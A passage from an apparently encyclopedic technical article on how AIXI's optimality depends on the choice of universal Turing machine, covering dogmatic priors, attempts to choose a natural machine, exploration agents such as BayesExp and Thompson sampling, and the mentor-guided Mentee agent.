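Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν),

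where V(π, ν) is its value at the start. This sum equals π's value in the universal mixture ξ, which is the quantity that AIXI maximises. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score by definition, provided that the measure and the agent use the same reference machine.

The choice of universal Turing machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Some policy minimises expected reward under the measure's prior, and a table of its actions for the first k steps gives a computable policy that scores nearly as low. By the corollary on imitation, AIXI under a suitable dogmatic prior scores almost the same as this computable policy.

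One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Let a be the first action AIXI takes, and let the measure's prior give weight 0.999 to an environment where a leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. By the same corollary, every computable policy, including the policy of doing nothing, comes close to the maximum score on some machine.

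One optimality property does hold whichever universal machine is used. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal under any universal prior. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy π is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another policy does better than π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. The class also contains an environment that produces that history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise, so the other policy does worse there. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine.

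## Attempts to remove the dependence on the machine, up to 2026

### Accepting the dependence

The simplest response to the 2015 theorem is to accept it. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior, whichever reference machine defines that prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal" and adds that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every individual environment.

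This view has some merit, because someone who believed with probability 7/8 that arm B would bring zero reward forever would be right to stay on arm A. But the dogmatic prior comes from a choice of programming language and doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. The guarantee is also easy to obtain, since even an agent that does nothing scores close to the best possible under some universal prior.

Genewein and colleagues note that many people consider the choice of machine irrelevant because of the invariance theorem, though the theorem does not limit how much two agents' rewards can differ. They concede that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much interesting data as possible. For an agent, this helps only if the data shows the results of actions the agent would not have tried.

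Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) still claim, in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, that AIXI "eventually behaves optimally" in the true environment if that environment has nonzero prior probability. They state this without proof in a summary of earlier theory, where they describe the hypotheses as computable Markov decision processes, and the claim is false even for environments of that kind.

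In the earlier pair of environments, action A always gives a reward of ½, and taking B once leads to heaven in one environment and hell in the other. If the agent gives heaven a weight of 0.4 and hell 0.6, it values B at 0.4 and takes A forever, even if the heaven version is true. A positive weight on the true environment guarantees only on-policy convergence, which means that the agent's predictions become accurate for the actions it actually takes.

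Hayashi and Takahashi also cite a convergence result for Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching all possible plans. That result compares Self-AIXI with AIXI by their values in the mixture ξ, so it cannot show that either does well in the true environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from the same year, reports the problem with AIXI correctly.

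### Choosing a natural machine

Leike and Hutter built the dogmatic machine to cause trouble. One might hope to exclude such machines by defining which machines are natural.

Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller as "remarkable but unsuccessful". Müller considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another, which is higher when the compiler is shorter. These probabilities define a process that moves from machine to machine. A stationary distribution assigns each machine a probability that the process leaves unchanged, so it could serve as a measure of naturalness that favours no particular starting machine. Such a distribution always exists for a finite collection of machines but not always for an infinite one, and Müller showed that none exists for this process.

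Another proposal starts from some trusted machine U and accepts a new machine U′ only if the compilers between them are short in both directions. The hope is that a machine with very short programs for strange environments would fail this test. Leike and Hutter worked out upper bounds on the compiler lengths for their own bad machines, and Leike later added a third machine:

| Bad prior | Extra bits to run U′ on U | Extra bits to run U on U′ |
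|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π, with ordinary weight ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel prior | K(U) + K(PA) + O(1) | 0 |

The test excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes. With a lifetime of a million steps, every program on the machine that defines this prior is more than a million bits long.

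A limit on the length of compilers to and from U can still admit the dogmatic machine U′. For the policy "always pull A" and ε = 1/8, running U's programs on U′ takes 3 extra bits. In the other direction, the compiler needs a description of U, a very short program for the policy and the number 1/8. A limit below 3 bits would exclude U′, but also many harmless variations on U.

The Gödel prior needs no extra bits in one direction. Leike designed it against AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI that runs only policies whose value it can prove. PA in the table stands for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Under the Gödel prior, AIXItl cannot derive the proofs it needs from these axioms, so it never acts.

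The test also depends on U. If U were a dogmatic machine, the test would favour other machines close to it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the proposal only moves the arbitrary choice from U′ to U.

Averaging over several machines does not avoid the choice either. Leike and Hutter proved that adding any environment of the class to a universal mixture, with suitable weights, gives another universal mixture. The average of two machines' mixtures is therefore also a universal mixture, and someone has to choose the weights in the average.

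An equal average of the dogmatic mixtures for "always pull A" and "always pull B" favours neither arm in advance, but it can still fix the agent on whichever arm it tries first. Suppose both dogmatic mixtures give the same ordinary mixture a weight of 1/8. Their average then gives 1/8 to the ordinary mixture, 7/16 to punishment for leaving A and 7/16 to punishment for leaving B. If the agent pulls A first and receives 0.3, this rules out punishment for leaving B. The ordinary mixture's weight rises to 2/9, so trying B is worth at most 2/9, or about 0.22. The agent stays on A for as long as it expects more than that from A. If it had started with B, it would have stayed on B for the same reason.

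Even if everyone agreed on a natural machine, AIXI would not be asymptotically optimal, because Orseau's theorem holds for every universal prior.

### Adding exploration

Some agents use the same kind of prior as AIXI but explore even when that prior does not make the information worth the price.

One of them is BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013. In Leike's version, the agent has a threshold ε_t that slowly falls to zero, and it repeats the following steps:

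1. Find the policy with the highest expected information gain over the effective horizon. Information gain is the reduction in the entropy of the weights on the hypotheses.
2. If the expected gain is above ε_t, follow that policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, take the action that AIXI would take, for one step.

In the dogmatic bandit, the weights of 1/8 and 7/8 have an entropy of about 0.54 bits, which is the most the agent can learn about which part of its prior is right. Pulling B would supply some of this information, but because pulling A supplies none, the information remains available until the threshold falls below it and the agent explores. With an ordinary weight of 2^(−20), the entropy is only about 0.00002 bits, and the agent may wait much longer. A worse machine can therefore delay the pull of B but not prevent it.

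Lattimore proved that BayesExp is *weakly asymptotically optimal*, which requires only the average gap to vanish. BayesExp passes this weaker test, which AIXI fails, in every environment of the class and with any reference machine, provided that the effective horizon grows slowly enough compared with the agent's age. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if the prior has finite entropy, exploration eventually becomes rare because there is only a finite amount of information to gain.

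Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again.

In the dogmatic bandit, about one draw in eight gives an ordinary environment instead of a punishing copy. If the ordinary environments in which B is the better arm carry a fraction q of the ordinary mixture's weight, the agent needs about 8/q draws on average before it tries B and learns that the threat was false. If the dogmatic machine needs k extra bits instead of 3, the 8 becomes 2^k. Each extra bit doubles the wait, which can be enormous but does end.

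Leike proves that the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero in every environment of the class. The theorem holds for any discount function and any prior that gives every environment a positive weight.

The intuition is easiest to follow in deterministic environments. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it receives less than predicted, and that environment loses weight. An environment that predicts too little reward may survive while the agent follows the policy that is optimal for it. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent still draws it from time to time, and the higher rewards it then receives rule out the pessimistic environment. The agent may never stop making mistakes altogether. Leike gives an example in which it tests a false prediction of high reward infinitely often, though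 less and less frequently.

Both agents explore for a whole horizon at a time because isolated random actions may discover too little. A reward may lie at the end of a long path with no rewards along the way. Cohen and colleagues add that an agent exploring with probability 1/t at step t may miss features of the environment that become visible only at exponentially growing intervals.

Leike also obtains a result about total reward. An environment is *recoverable* if an agent that has followed any policy up to step t, even the worst, can switch to the optimal one and lose only a share of its value that tends to zero as t grows. In such an environment, Thompson sampling's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, tends to zero, provided that the discount weights are positive and never increase and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Unlike the self-optimizing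 theorem, which required a prior without traps, this result allows the prior to include every computable environment, even those with traps, because only the true environment has to be recoverable.

A bandit is recoverable, so if its arms have payouts of 0.3 and 0.9, Thompson sampling approaches an average reward of 0.9 per step on any reference machine. AIXI does not do so on every machine. The difference in total reward between two Thompson samplers with different reference machines may still grow, but more slowly than the number of steps.

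In 2012, Peter Sunehag and Hutter proposed optimism, in which the agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its experience has not ruled out. This method is also asymptotically optimal, though Cohen and colleagues say the guarantee covers only a restricted set of environments.

### The price of exploring everything

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even when nothing dangerous can happen. Leike considers a bandit in which arm 1 gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown arm gives 1 and all the others give 0. Suppose there are 101 arms and arm 1 gives 0.999. With γ = 0.99 and equal weights on the possibilities, the Bayesian agent always pulls arm 1 and loses 0.1 units of reward in 100 steps relative to the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50 units to gain 0.001 per step afterwards.

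Asymptotic optimality has much worse consequences where mistakes can be permanent. Cohen and colleagues assume that no policy's value approaches 1 in the true environment, so near-perfect rewards never become permanent. They prove that if an agent is asymptotically optimal in the strict sense in all computable environments, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing many others.

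The proof begins by showing that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose that in some recurring situation the agent could follow a certain computable policy for m steps, but does so only n times and then never again. Consider a second environment that behaves like the true one until the agent has followed the policy once more, and then gives reward 1 forever. This environment is computable, and the agent sees the same percepts in both, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second environment it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something clearly lower, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. (Orseau used a similar environment to show that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal.)

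If the policy destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1% on each attempt, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most 0.99^n, which is below 1 in 20,000 after 1,000 attempts and tends to zero as n grows.

For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem is slightly weaker and guarantees the event only if opportunities for it make up a lasting share of the agent's time. Cohen and colleagues apply their results to BayesExp and Thompson sampling, and say that both agents try everything even without the assumption about the true environment. They count Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, although Leike's thesis proves only that the expected gap vanishes and leaves open whether the weak form holds.

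This drawback is hard to avoid, because before an agent has tried an action or seen anything similar, its only warning against the action comes from its prior. A guarantee for every universal prior must also cover the dogmatic prior, whose warnings are false. The agent must therefore be willing to take an action despite any such warning, even a true one. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great.

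### Letting someone else choose the exploration

A person who knows which actions are safe could choose them for the agent. In the simplest version, an operator overrides the agent's choices during a learning phase and then lets it act for itself. In the dogmatic bandit, after one forced pull of B, the agent keeps pulling B without further overrides.

For any one machine, a long enough phase of thorough exploration would give the agent accurate beliefs about both arms, but no fixed length is enough for every machine. If the phase lasts T steps, the punishing copies can be changed to behave exactly like the originals during those steps, whatever the agent does, and to punish only later departures from "always pull A". The learning phase then cannot change the odds between the originals and the copies. With an ordinary weight of 1/8, the agent goes back to A after step T, even though it has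 seen B yield 0.9 many times. The new machine must store T, which takes only 20 bits for a phase of a million steps.

The operator also has to know what is dangerous. If the operator forces the agent to try everything, the agent runs into the same traps as BayesExp.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, whose learning phase has no fixed end. At each step, Mentee either acts as a Bayesian agent would or lets a mentor, possibly a human, choose the action. It has one prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies, both with finite entropy. The more Mentee expects to learn by following the mentor for a while, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose.

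If the effective horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting, two results hold with probability 1. Mentee's probability of asking the mentor tends to zero, because there is only finite information to gain, and in the long run Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. Mentee can also do better than the mentor, which an agent that only imitated the mentor could not expect to do.

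In the bandit example, a mentor who pulls A nine times in ten and B once in ten earns an average of 0.36 per step. If Mentee stayed on A, it would earn 0.3, which is less than it is guaranteed. B must therefore eventually be pulled, and the first pull refutes the dogmatic prior's threat. Mentee can then earn 0.9 at every step. But if the mentor never pulls B, the guarantee is only 0.3, and a dogmatic prior can keep Mentee on A forever. Mentee's guaranteed minimum thus depends on the mentor instead of the reference machine.

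The mentor need not be an expert at the task but must be able to avoid disasters. In an earlier result by Kosoy, which Cohen and colleagues describe, the agent takes only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. Its total loss stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. That result applies only to environments with a finite number of fully observable states, whereas Mentee's guarantees cover all computable environments. However, Mentee's guarantees do not rule out its entering a trap when it acts on its own mistaken forecast.

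Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The other squares gave a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, and it let the mentor choose in about 7% of steps. The agents without a mentor explored until they fell into traps. All agents started with uniform beliefs about what each square contained, so the experiment tested safe exploration but not recovery from a dogmatic prior.
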